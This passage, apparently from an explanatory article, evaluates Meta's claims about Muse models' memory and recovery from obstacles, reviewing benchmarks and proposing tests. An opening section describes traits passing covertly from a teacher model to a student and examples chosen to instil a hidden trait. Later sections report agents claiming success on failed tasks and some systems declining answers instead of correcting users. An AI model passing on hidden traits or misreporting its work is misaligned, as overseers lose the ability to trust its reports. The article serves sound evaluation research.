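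The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, meaning that their training had started from different weights. A short calculation shows why. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights that it shares with the student, and let J be the matrix that describes how much each output on the training text changes with each weight. If the changes are small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this direction with Δ is

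ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays put, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. With different starting weights the student has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Whether this could happen with Muse Wonder depends on what Meta built the specialized models from. Meta says Muse Wonder has a larger base model than the Muse Spark series, so specialized models built on a Spark base would not share Wonder's starting weights, and subliminal learning of the kind Cloud and colleagues found would be unlikely. The effect is more plausible if Meta made the specialized models by cutting down Muse Wonder itself, a common way to produce a smaller model.

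Using a different base model may not give complete protection. In February 2026, Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues described a way to choose examples from ordinary training data so that a model trained on them acquires a trait that no single example reveals. The chosen examples also worked on models with different architectures. The researchers selected them on purpose, so this does not show that a teacher model would produce the effect by accident. It is still a reason for care when one model chooses another's training examples.

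More often, the traits that pass on are visible in the training text. If Muse Wonder tends to agree too readily with users, its written answers will show it, and any student model trained to copy them will learn the same habit, whatever its base model.

### How good the teacher is

In October Meta published fourteen rows of results for Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Nine rows cover personal and professional agent work, four cover coding and one is an overall index. Meta compared the two models with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. By the PyTorchKR post's count, one of the two Wonder models came first in seven rows and Claude Opus 5.5 in six.

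Most of those first places belong to Muse Wonder Full. The standard Muse Wonder beat all three competitors in only four rows. The Stochastic Parrot counted five wins and nine losses for Muse Wonder against Claude Opus 5.5, and eight wins and six losses for Muse Wonder Full. Meta has not said which of the two taught the specialized models.

Muse Wonder Full leads in coding, law and memory, though the memory test is Meta's own. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reported that it passed 13.1% of the tasks in a test of legal work, which gives no credit for partly correct answers. The closest competitor, GPT-6 Astra, passed 8.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 did better at rebuilding complete programs (70.5% to 59%), on a health test, and on OSWorld, which tests how well a model operates a computer and is perhaps the closest of these to what Muse does in a browser. Meta cautioned that it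 ran the competing models on a best-effort basis and may not have chosen the best prompts and tools for them, so a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

The overall index comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests. At launch it gave Muse Wonder 52 points, Muse Wonder Full 56 and Claude Opus 5.5 58. By 9 November, Muse Wonder had 44 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.3, an older and cheaper model, had scored 62 in September. It is more likely that the index became harder than that Meta's models got worse. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine current tests, several of them new versions of tests the firm has retired. Scores from different months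 can't be compared unless they come from the same version of the index.

At least one outside test was much less favourable. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a set of 60 programming tasks that require judgement, such as recognizing when correct code should not be released. On its *DAYJOB* page, Muse Wonder scores 16.1%, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and far below GPT-6 Astra at 31.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.6%. With 60 tasks, chance could move Muse Wonder's score by about nine points either way, which is too little to explain the gap with Opus. Muse Wonder is a strong model, but its rank varies widely between kinds of work.

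### Whether the teacher's results carry over

The specialized models may not share all of Muse Wonder's strengths. In its research, Meta attributed Muse Wonder Full's unexpectedly good results on untargeted tasks to a larger, stronger base model. If that is right, a student model with a smaller base could match Muse Wonder on the tasks it was trained on but do worse on unusual ones.

The evidence for Meta's explanation is limited because Meta compared only two models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full, which may differ in their later training as well as in their bases. To isolate the effect of the base, Meta would have to give the same later training to bases of different sizes. The explanation is still plausible, and it agrees with the finding that larger models forget less.

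Muse Ember, the small model that Meta released three days after the specialized ones, shows that a small model can trail a large one by much more on some tasks than on others. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it scored 36 on the overall index, eight points below Muse Wonder, and cost $0.14 per task against $6.95. It scored 68.1% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, level with Muse Wonder. (Meta's table lists 37.8 for Muse Ember on a test of the same name, so Meta and Artificial Analysis probably scored it differently.) It answered only 21.1% of factual questions correctly, the lowest share among models with similar overall scores, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. Meta's launch post does not name Muse Wonder as Muse Ember's teacher, so these results are evidence about small models in general. They make it plausible that a cheap model could match Muse Wonder at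 routine errands while knowing much less.

Muse Wonder's results therefore make Meta's claims more plausible but don't confirm them. Most of the fourteen rows and nearly all of the overall index concern professional work, coding and science. A model could do well in all of these and still order Anna a cake with almonds. Neither Meta nor any outside tester appears to have published a benchmark score for the specialized models, so the 2.4 and the 67% seem to be the only public measurements of their abilities.

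## How to test whether an assistant forgets

A good test of forgetting measures how often Muse fails to use something the task needs. It also identifies which step failed, because the problem may need fixing in the model or in the software around it.

### Following one fact

Suppose a user tells Muse in September that her daughter's school ends at 3 pm. In October she mentions that it now ends at 3:30. In November she asks Muse to book her daughter a dentist's appointment straight after school.

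Muse can use the school hours only if the software stores and retrieves them and the model then takes them into account, as with the friend's nut allergy. *PersistBench* (2026), a research benchmark on stored memories, describes the record in a typical assistant as a set of short statements about the user. ChatGPT may add to the set after any message, while Claude does so at the end of a session. A remark about school hours during a conversation about something else may not seem important enough to keep.

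Simple systems copy every stored statement into each new conversation. Systems with larger records search them first, often with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so a search for "dentist's appointment" will find the dentist's address but may miss the school hours.

The school hours have also changed, so the model has to use 3:30 rather than 3:00. The fact can therefore get lost in four ways:

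| Failure | What went wrong | What a tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | No record of the school hours exists | Muse can't give the hours even in reply to a direct question |
| Not retrieved | The record exists, but the search missed it | Muse books 11 am, yet gives the right hours in reply to a direct question |
| Retrieved but ignored | The hours were in the context window and had no effect | The same; only a log of the context window shows the difference |
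| Outdated version used | Muse went by the September hours | Muse books 3:10 pm |

An outdated version can have any of the other three causes: the software never stored the change, the search found only the September statement, or the model had both and used the wrong one. It is worth counting separately because it does more harm. An assistant that has no school hours may ask for them, but one that has the old hours will probably book without asking. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) describes the result of such a stale memory as a confidently wrong action.

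Meta can tell from its logs whether a search failed or the assistant ignored a fact. Users have less evidence, although the developer Peter James found some session records on his own Muse virtual machine.

### Why a long context window is not enough

Muse Wonder can take in 1,048,576 tokens at once, or roughly 800,000 English words, according to the PyTorchKR post on its release. The software could therefore put months of conversation into the window instead of searching for the relevant parts. This would prevent the first two failures for as long as everything fit, but it would not prevent the other two.

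*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several models at eight points in a growing conversation. Each time, the models were given the whole history so far and asked about facts in it. The relevant messages were always in the context window. Qwen3.5-35B, a model from Alibaba, correctly answered 69% of questions about the current state of a fact at the first two points and 33% at the last two. On questions about how a fact had changed over time, its accuracy fell from 49% to 7%. Google's Gemini-3-Flash did somewhat better on current facts, falling from 66% to 40%.

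Newer models are better at finding things in long texts. PyTorchKR reported that the score for retrieval from a 1-million-token context rose from 55.5 to 98.1 with Muse Spark 1.3. If Muse ran on that model before November, it was already good at finding a passage when told what to look for. But a request to book a dentist doesn't mention school hours, so the model has to infer that they matter. Meta counts this ability as part of Active Memory.

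The order of messages in a full history shows which version of a fact is the latest. When Mishra and Mishra gave an agent complete transcripts of its earlier sessions, it used the latest value in 95% to 100% of tasks that involved a changed fact. But their histories were only a few short sessions long, so the agent had little other text to sort through. Even then, it completed only 60% of the customer-service tasks that needed several facts, although the transcripts contained all of those facts. In the one set of tasks for which they give the comparison, full transcripts also cost 2.7 times as much per session as no memory.

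### Meta's MemoryBench

Meta measured Muse Wonder's memory with MemoryBench, an internal test that outsiders can't run for themselves. The Stochastic Parrot listed the scores from Meta's October chart:

| Model | MemoryBench score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 85.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.0 |

If the score is the percentage of items that a model got right, Muse Wonder failed on 14.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 18.5%, about 1.3 times the rate. Whether this 4.1-point lead could be luck depends on the number of items, which Meta's model card omits. If each model had separate yes-or-no items, Meta would need about 630 per model for the lead to fall outside the usual 95% margin of error. It would probably need fewer if both models answered the same items.

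Muse Wonder Full is stronger than Muse Wonder on most of Meta's tests, but it scored no higher on MemoryBench. This is mildly encouraging for the specialized models, because if extra ability doesn't raise the score, a smaller model may lose little. The score still can't tell us how often Muse forgets, because that also depends on what the product stores and how it searches.

A public research benchmark from 2025 is also called MemoryBench, and at least one report on Muse Wonder confused the two. The public benchmark simulates users who give feedback, then checks whether a system learns from it. A score on one test can't be used to predict a score on the other.

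### How the public benchmarks work

Many current memory tests build on LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues presented in 2025. A system receives a long history of conversations and then answers questions about it. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes the test as having 500 questions of six types. Some require the system to find a single fact from one session. Others require it to combine several sessions, work out when something was true, or give the new value of a fact that changed. Some questions have no answer in the history, and the system should decline to answer them.

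LongMemEval's histories are about 115,000 tokens long, less than half the context window of the first Muse Spark. A system can therefore do well by reading the whole history, but a personal agent's history will eventually grow too long for that. The benchmark's changes to facts are also simple. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the updates to a fact span at most two sessions.

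Genies' own benchmark, Memora, is much harder in this respect. According to *When Memory Spans Months*, a typical question about a three-month history draws on about 28 sessions and requires tracking about 15 updates or deletions. Answers gain points for using the current fact and lose points for reusing an outdated one. Without that penalty, a system asked about a school's hours could list both the old and new ones and get full marks.

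*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) addresses another weakness of some older tests, which supply the whole text at once. A real assistant receives information gradually and has to select what to keep before the questions arrive, so this benchmark supplies its material in pieces. It also tests selective forgetting, the ability to drop information that no longer holds.

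### Changed facts

Mishra and Mishra tested how agents use a fact rather than whether they can repeat it. In one session, a simulated user tells the agent something, such as the refund a customer has agreed to, and asks it not to act yet. In some cases the amount changes in a later session. The agent is then given a task in another session that requires the amount. A program checks in advance that the amount appears nowhere in the task or in the agent's other data. Agents without memory failed all of these tasks, as they should if the tasks can only be done by remembering.

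They compared several kinds of storage with the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives the success rates for facts that had changed:

| Storage | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with embeddings | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| List of facts, with new values replacing old ones | 95% | 75% | 100% |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 100% | 70% | 100% |

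The search did badly because it returned old and new values together without showing which came later. Adding the search to the list of facts gave worse results than the list alone, because the search brought back values that the list had already replaced.

Changing only the storage moved success by up to 60 points, so Meta could have greatly reduced forgetting without changing the model. Success also depended on the model, ranging from 30% to 95% on changed facts when the search stayed the same.

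Agents also failed to use facts that were in their context window. In 55 tasks the search put the latest value there, but the agent used it in only 30. The true number may be a little higher, because the program that checked for the value sometimes missed it when it was in a different format. Most of these results come from small models, but a smaller check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 found the same pattern.

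*MemTrace* found a similar weakness in 13 systems, tested on 835 items about 20 simulated users. Long and colleagues asked about the current state of a fact, an earlier state, and how it had changed. At the last two points in the history, the best system answered 36.5% of the questions correctly. Most of the systems wrote their answers with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so Muse should do much better. The ranking by type of question is more informative than the overall score. The best system correctly answered 45% of questions about current facts and 51% of those about earlier ones, but only 13% of those about the change.

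Long and colleagues concluded that systems rarely fail because they can't find the evidence. A simple search found the right session for 279 of 300 questions, but the system they had built on that search answered only 59 correctly. When they gave the answering model the exact passage, it correctly answered more than 80% of the questions the system had missed.

That conclusion depends on what counts as retrieval. A session can be long, and a system that finds the right session but passes on the wrong part of it has arguably still failed to retrieve the fact. The case is clearer for the models that read the whole history, because they had the evidence and did not use it.

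### Questions the assistant should not answer

An assistant that never declines will sometimes make things up. If the user asks Muse to send flowers to her aunt and has never given the address, Muse should ask for it. If the request contains a mistake, as in "school still ends at 3, so book the dentist for 3:15", Muse should point out that school now ends at 3:30 rather than just decline.

*MemTrace* tests both situations. The systems differed widely:

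| System | Made up an answer about something never mentioned | Corrected a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (stores extracted notes) | 0.7% | 14.6% |
| A-Mem (stores linked notes) | 2.6% | 20.1% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 3.4% | 76.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (reads the full history) | 3.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (reads the full history) | 10.4% | 88.6% |

Mem0 very rarely invented answers (first column), but when the user said something false, it declined to answer in 82.5% of cases instead of correcting the user. Such caution would be tiresome in a personal agent. Keyword search, a decades-old method, did well in both columns, so a developer can build a system that rarely invents answers and still often corrects false statements.

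A test of Muse needs both kinds of question. If a new version asks the user to repeat things more often, it will make fewer wrong bookings, and a test that counts only wrong bookings would score this as better memory.

### Recall and use

Direct questions make memory look better than it is in practice. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) had 40 people talk regularly to an AI diary companion for four months, then picked out 72 moments when a user referred to something from an earlier conversation. Only ten of these were questions like "do you remember?", and the rest were remarks such as "as I mentioned before".

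In one case, a user said she would relax with the music the companion had recommended. The model had every earlier message in its context window, but it wished her calm and comfort without naming any music. When asked directly, the same model listed Bruno Mars, Ryuichi Sakamoto and others.

Across all 72 moments, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions correctly, but its ordinary replies mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts. The second figure exaggerates the problem, because a friendly reply doesn't need to name five musicians. A fairer measure is the share of replies that showed any memory of the subject, which was 22.2%. Sumida and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for the companion and found the same gap in stronger models.

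Users were also noticeably more satisfied with sessions in which the companion picked up such a reference, while its accuracy on direct questions made no difference. The sample was only 48 sessions, and a session may go well for many other reasons. Still, to test whether Muse has become more useful, evaluators should give it tasks rather than ask what it remembers.

### A test with 50 planted facts

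Readers can adapt these designs to test Muse or another assistant. The main obstacle is getting access to the old version. Meta replaces models on its servers, so anyone who didn't test Muse before 6 November probably can't test the old version now. Developers can still reach Muse Spark 1.3 through Meta's API, but they would have to supply their own storage and would be testing only the model. For most people, the test is more useful for the next update. They can run it now, save the results, and run it again after the update.

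1. Open a new account and invent 50 facts. They should be hard to guess. An assistant that has forgotten a preference for aisle seats will still book one about half the time, but it won't hit on a friend's 5:40 pm train by luck. Invented facts also keep private details out of the record.
2. Mention the facts over ten sessions, five in each, in the middle of ordinary requests. Say "please remember this" for only a few of them, because an explicit request makes storage much more likely.
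3. In two further sessions, change ten of the facts, again in passing.
4. Wait two weeks and use the assistant for other things in the meantime.
5. In new conversations, set tasks that need the facts without mentioning them. Let 25 tasks need one fact each and five tasks need five facts each, so that every fact comes up once. Add ten tasks that depend on something you never said, and a few requests that contain a false statement.
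6. Ask for drafts, so that the assistant doesn't send real emails or buy anything.

Before each task, the tester should check that the answer isn't available elsewhere. If the school's newsletter is in the mailbox, Muse can look up the hours without remembering anything. Mishra and Mishra had a related problem when some agents paid refunds as soon as they were given the amount, so the later task was already complete when it began. The researchers then counted a success only if the agent achieved it during the task itself.

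For each of the 50 facts, the tester records whether the draft used the current value, the old value or neither. After all the tasks are finished, the tester asks directly about every fact the assistant failed to use. If the assistant can't answer, it probably never stored the fact. If it can, either the search didn't return the fact during the task or the model didn't use it. Asking earlier could lead the assistant to store or retrieve something that affects the next task.

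Testers should repeat the whole test at least three times for each version, since the same model can give different replies to the same request. Each run should use a new account, because any record left after deleting the memories in an old account would help the later run. If possible, someone who doesn't know which version produced the drafts should grade them.

A researcher with access through an API can automate most of this cheaply. Mishra and Mishra ran 23,440 sessions for $42.57.

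### Comparing the same items in pairs

Both versions should get the same facts and tasks, and the comparison should go item by item. Suppose that the old version forgets 12 of 50 facts and the new one forgets 5. This is a ratio of 2.4, the same as Meta's. The pairs might look like this:

| | New version used the fact | New version forgot it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version used the fact | 37 | 1 |
| Old version forgot it | 8 | 4 |

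The 41 facts on which the versions agree don't help to decide which is better. Of the other nine, eight favour the new version. If the two were equally good, each of these nine would be like a coin toss, and a split of 8 to 1 or more in either direction would come up about 4% of the time. If the tester ignored the pairs and compared 12 of 50 with 5 of 50, the figure would be about 11%. Pairing helps because it removes the effect of some facts being harder to remember than others.

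A paired comparison can use only items that have results from both versions. *Drawing on Memory* (2026) compared two ways of storing memories on 100 questions from LongMemEval. A technical fault spoiled one question for one method, so the comparison used the other 99.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the assistant forgets each fact independently, but a fault at the end of a session could make it lose all five facts from that session at once. The repeated runs help show whether a good result came from one lucky session.

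### When every model gets full marks

A test can't rank models if it is too easy for all of them, a problem statisticians call a ceiling effect. The Stochastic Parrot gave a 24-item recall probe to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four scored 24 out of 24, so they may differ in ways the probe couldn't detect. The Stochastic Parrot could not include Muse Wonder because the service rejected its request over a data-retention setting.

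A perfect score on only 24 items is weak evidence of a good memory. A model that forgets 10% of the time would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. The chance rises to 56% for a model that forgets 2.4% of the time and 79% for one that forgets 1% of the time. If those last two models both took the test, both would get perfect scores about 44% of the time, although one forgets 2.4 times as often as the other.

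Making the items harder improves the test faster than adding more of them. Following the public benchmarks, the tester can use older facts, change them several times, and set tasks that don't hint at what the assistant should remember. The tester should set the difficulty before seeing any results, to avoid selecting items that the old version happened to fail.

Tasks that need several facts are harder still, because small failures accumulate, as they did with the dinner invitation. If an assistant forgets each fact with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it remembers all *k* facts a task needs is (1 − *p*)^*k*. For forgetting rates of 24% and 10%, this gives:

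| Facts needed | Tasks intact at 24% | Tasks intact at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 90% |
| 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 5 | 25% | 59% |
| 10 | 6% | 35% |

With five facts, the gap between the two versions is 34 points instead of 14. Users would also notice the change more, because the assistant would go from usually getting a trip plan wrong to getting it right more than half the time.

If an assistant tends to lose facts together, more tasks stay intact than the table suggests. In the extreme case, where it either remembers all five facts or loses all five, 76% of tasks stay intact at the higher forgetting rate and 90% at the lower one. Running many five-fact tasks would show where a real assistant falls between this case and the table's figures. If it loses whole groups of facts, each from a single session, the likely cause is the software that saves the sessions, and a better model may not fix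 the problem.

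## How to test whether an assistant recovers when plans change

Meta's 67% figure applies to tasks with obstacles. To test it, a tester has to add obstacles to tasks and then check what the assistant has actually done by the end.

### One dinner booking

Suppose a user asks Muse to book a table for six at an Italian restaurant near the theatre on Friday at seven. The play starts at nine, dinner may cost up to $50 a head, and Anna can't eat nuts. The restaurant turns out to be full. Getting from there to a dinner takes four steps:

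- Noticing the obstacle: some booking pages accept the request anyway and put the party on a waiting list. An agent that mistakes this for a confirmation will report success.
- Finding an allowed alternative: a table at 7:15 leaves time for the play, while one at 8:30 doesn't. Another restaurant would have to be close by, cost no more than $50 a head and have something for Anna.
- Asking the user: a delay of 15 minutes hardly needs a question, but Thai food instead of Italian probably does. An agent that asks about everything hands the work back to the user.
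- Finishing: Muse books the new table, corrects the calendar, tells the guests and leaves no second booking behind.

An agent can be good at one step and bad at the next. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for unfinished work in a simulated office and then do it, tested 17 models. The weaker models mostly failed to find the tasks. Those in the middle found them but often did not go on to do them, and the strongest mostly failed while doing the work. A model's precision in identifying tasks was only weakly related to how well it did them. Finding a task is different from noticing an obstacle, but the result is a good reason to record each step separately.

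Getting unstuck and completing the task are also different measures. If Muse books another restaurant but doesn't tell the guests, it has got unstuck without completing the task, because the guests will still go to the wrong place.

An assistant may make a good choice far more often than it finishes the job. In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) reports that 522 of 531 attempts at a dinner-planning task picked the right restaurant, but only 152 met every requirement. Another 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported the choice on budget or timing, which many users wouldn't mind. Without that requirement, the completion rate would have been 91% instead of 29%.

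### FocusBench and SWE-Marathon

Meta's October post names two tests of persistence. One is FocusBench, which Meta says it uses to evaluate focus, but the post doesn't describe the tasks, how many there are, or the rule for deciding that a model has got past an obstacle. The rule matters because Meta's definition of Active Focus includes asking for clarification. A test might reward an agent for asking a question, such as whether Thai food is acceptable, or count the question as a failure to carry on.

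A FocusBench score is therefore hard to interpret. Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinize.

The other test, SWE-Marathon, is public. When it came out in June, *SWE-Marathon* (2026) had 20 very long programming projects, such as rebuilding a software library or copying an entire web application, with a median of 2,347 steps. Meta reports a score of 57.5 for the Wonder series, but PyTorchKR found that the benchmark's public leaderboard listed Muse Wonder Full at 53.1%, only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

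The reason for the gap is unclear. Meta may have used different agent software, more reasoning effort or another version of the benchmark. The gap could also plausibly be due to luck, since each of the 20 tasks is worth five points and the gap is only 4.4. A score of 57.5% would be eleven and a half tasks, so it is probably an average over several runs or includes partial credit. To check the number, developers would need a Muse Code subscription, which costs at least $50 a month.

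Even a reliable score on SWE-Marathon would be weak evidence about whether Muse can recover when dinner plans change. A coding agent can rerun a failed test repeatedly, but a restaurant may give the last table to someone else while Muse tries another approach.

### Grading by final state

To check whether an agent finished a task, it is better to compare the final bookings, payments and calendar entries with what they should be than to rely on the agent's own report, which is poor evidence. Two agents can then take different routes and both pass.

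*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in Thinkingbox, a benchmark from Microsoft and several universities. It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each task, a language model plays a customer or employee who requests something, such as a changed booking, and reveals some details only if the agent asks. The agent looks up records, follows the company's rules and makes changes in a database. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and the agent fails the task if any value is wrong or any change is missing or extra.

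Failed runs often looked successful. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 85%, the agent ended the conversation normally. In 81%, it had also used a tool that changes records, and in 67%, its last tool response also contained no explicit error. A tester who relied on all three signs would have passed two thirds of the failures. The database comparison also showed unintended extra changes in 43% of failed runs.

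On average across the models, 80% of failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. In one case, an employee with read access to an administration tool asked for edit access. The agent tried to grant it, but the request failed because the employee already had some form of access. The company's rules explained how to change an access level, but the agent did not recover from the error.

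The 80% is partly due to the sorting method, because Li and colleagues put any run with an unrecovered error into this group first, even if it had other faults. The share was 96% for Claude Opus 5. It therefore makes sense for Meta to work on recovering from errors, since a strong agent that did so reliably might avoid many of its remaining failures.

Training can help an assistant recover when plans change. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, completed 51.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning with Thinkingbox's grades as the reward and 60.8% afterward, compared with 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra. But Qwen was trained and tested in the same sandbox, so its gain may not carry over to other kinds of errands.

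### Repeated attempts and pass^k

A user who has Muse book a table every Friday needs it to succeed every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the share of tasks that a system completes in all of *k* separate attempts. By contrast, pass@k is the share it completes at least once in *k* attempts. The two are equal when *k* is 1, and the gap between them widens as *k* grows.

If an agent completes task *i* with probability θᵢ and its attempts are independent, it will succeed *k* times in a row with probability θᵢ^*k*. For a benchmark with *M* tasks,

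pass^*k* = (1/*M*) Σ θᵢ^*k*

In Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of single attempts. Over 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks, it succeeded every time on 241 (47.5%), failed every time on 106, and had mixed results on the other 160. If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success, the probability of 20 successes in a row would be 0.665²⁰, about 0.03%, and Opus 5 would be unlikely to have a perfect record on even one task.

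Its failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks. With two tasks, an agent that always completes one and never completes the other averages 50%, and its pass^20 is also 50%. An agent that completes each task half the time has the same average, but its pass^20 is about one in a million.

Models with similar averages differ a lot in this respect:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks completed all 20 times | Tasks never completed |
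|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (48%) | 106 (21%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25%) | 45 (9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (46%) | 147 (29%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13%) | 31 (6%) |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but Opus 5 succeeds reliably on nearly twice as many tasks. An agent that keeps failing the same tasks is easier to work with than one that fails unpredictably, because its user can learn which tasks to do herself. However, retrying those tasks is of little use.

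Kimi-K3, by contrast, completed 94% of the tasks at least once, so another attempt often helped. But each attempt in Thinkingbox starts with a fresh copy of the database. In real life, a failed attempt may leave a duplicate booking or confuse the restaurant, so these figures overstate how much retrying alone can achieve.

An agent can get better at getting unstuck by overcoming obstacles that used to stop it every time, or by consistently overcoming those that used to stop it only sometimes. Meta's 67% could come from either kind of improvement, and only repeated runs of the same tasks would show which.

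### Everyday tasks, long projects and changing events

Thinkingbox tested 18 models, none from Meta, and its simulated user never changes the goal. Other benchmarks are closer to the tasks people give Muse.

The OpenClaw Foundation, which develops an open-source agent, created ShellBench with several partners. The benchmark's 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million anonymized interactions with agents. In a typical task, the agent gets a request of about 43 words and a workspace of 188 files, including emails, receipts and calendar exports. Most tasks contain a complication, such as an outdated record, conflicting information or a malicious instruction. In 90 of the tasks, the agent has to meet every required criterion on a list, while the other ten are checked by code.

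The leading models failed about four attempts in ten. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 61.9%. GPT-6 Astra also tended to pass or fail the same tasks each time. It completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%. Koc cautions that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge, which graded each run only once.

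ShellBench included two Muse models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the standard Muse Wonder passed roughly four tasks in ten. That is well behind the leaders, although Meta had presented the model as state of the art for personal agents. The benchmark ran the teacher, Muse Wonder, in other companies' agent software, so the result does not show how well the specialized models work inside Muse.

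Rubio-Licht also reported that 51% of failures in ShellBench involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. Agents also commonly failed to use facts they had in the memory tests. Meta's two claims may therefore overlap, because a model that keeps better track of what it has found will also finish more tasks.

*EverydayBench* (2026) sets 77 tasks, such as product recommendations and travel plans, and checks the results against the live web. The best agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and with Fable 5.1, each passed 54.55% of the tasks. Across all 23 combinations of model and software, only 32.3% of runs passed. The best agents did about as well on EverydayBench as on ShellBench, though the two differ in tasks and grading.

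Success is much rarer on long projects. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) contains 32 everyday projects collected from people with diverse backgrounds. The agents work in a simulated world with 70 web applications, and a project can take thousands of steps. Later parts depend on earlier decisions, as the size of a wedding cake depends on the guest list. The strongest model completed 31.5% of the subtasks with minimal software around it and 38.5% with full agent software. No combination of model and software completed a whole project.

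That last result is expected, because failures accumulate over a project's many subtasks. The more informative finding is that agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a project than on the same subtasks in isolation, even though the grading was identical. An agent that can rebook a table as a single task may still fail to do it halfway through planning a wedding.

Some tests also add requirements partway through. In *π-Bench* (2026), a personal assistant receives an incomplete request, and some of the missing requirements may emerge only after the assistant has produced a first version. This is like a user mentioning the play only after Muse has found a table for 8:30.

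Gaia2, a benchmark Meta released in September 2025, is probably the closest match to the November claim. It simulates a phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps, and time keeps passing while the agent works. In its adaptability tests, events force the agent to revise its plan. For example, a friend who was going to view a flat with the user may write that she prefers a different flat or time, and the agent has to rearrange the viewing.

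When Gaia2 was released, the best model, GPT-5, completed 42% of the scenarios. That result is more than a year old and predates the Muse family, so it is weak evidence about current agents. But Meta could run the old and new versions of Muse through Gaia2 and publish both scores. Readers could then use tasks they can inspect to check the claim about getting unstuck.

### A test with a changed constraint

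Readers can run a smaller comparison themselves on the current version of Muse and repeat it after the next update. They need perhaps 20 errands, each with a plain form, in which nothing goes wrong, and a changed form, in which a constraint changes partway through. For instance, after Muse proposes a restaurant, the user writes that eight people are coming instead of six and that the limit is now $35 a head.

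Some changes should come from elsewhere, so that Muse has to notice them without being told. The tester can add an appointment to a test calendar, or have a friend play the restaurant and reply that it is full. It's best to tie each change to an event, such as the first proposal, because a fast agent might finish before a change that comes after ten minutes. (Obstacles that ought to stop an agent, such as a payment the user has refused, need tasks of their own.)

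Results on the plain form show whether a better score on the changed tasks reflects better recovery. Suppose that success on the changed tasks rises from 30% to 50%, a 67% improvement under the most natural reading of Meta's figure. If success on the plain tasks stays at 80%, the new version has become better at coping with changes. But if success on the plain tasks rises from 60% to 100%, the change halves both versions' success rates, so the new version is better at errands in general and no better at recovering.

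#### Checking the final state

The tester should write down the correct final state before the first run. For the changed dinner it might be:

| Record | Correct final state |
|---|---|
| Bookings | Exactly one, for eight people, on Friday, early enough for the play |
| Cost | At most $35 a head, with no cancellation fee for the first table |
| Calendar | One entry, with the new restaurant and time |
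| Messages | Every guest has the new details, and nobody else has received anything |

A run passes only if the assistant gets all four steps right: noticing, finding an alternative, asking and finishing. If a run fails, the tester notes which step went wrong. The test uses test accounts and a fictional restaurant so that no real businesses are involved.

#### Keeping conditions equal

Both versions need the same starting records, tools and time limit. Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* kept models unchanged while adding to the tools, skills and helper agents around them, and found that agents could start failing tasks they had previously solved. If Meta adds a new booking tool in the same update as a new model, a before-and-after test inside Muse will measure their combined effect. Giving the new version more time would favour it, since an agent that can try six restaurants will find a table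 more often than one that has to stop after two.

The tester's replies can also differ between the two versions. If Muse asks whether Thai food is acceptable, both versions should get the same reply from a script written in advance. If a language model writes the replies instead, it may make up details. Li and colleagues had two other models check the simulated users in Thinkingbox, and those models flagged 6.3% of the users' follow-up messages as having no basis in the facts of the task. The true rate may be lower, because human reviewers agreed with these flags much less often than with the favourable judgements.

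#### Repeating the runs

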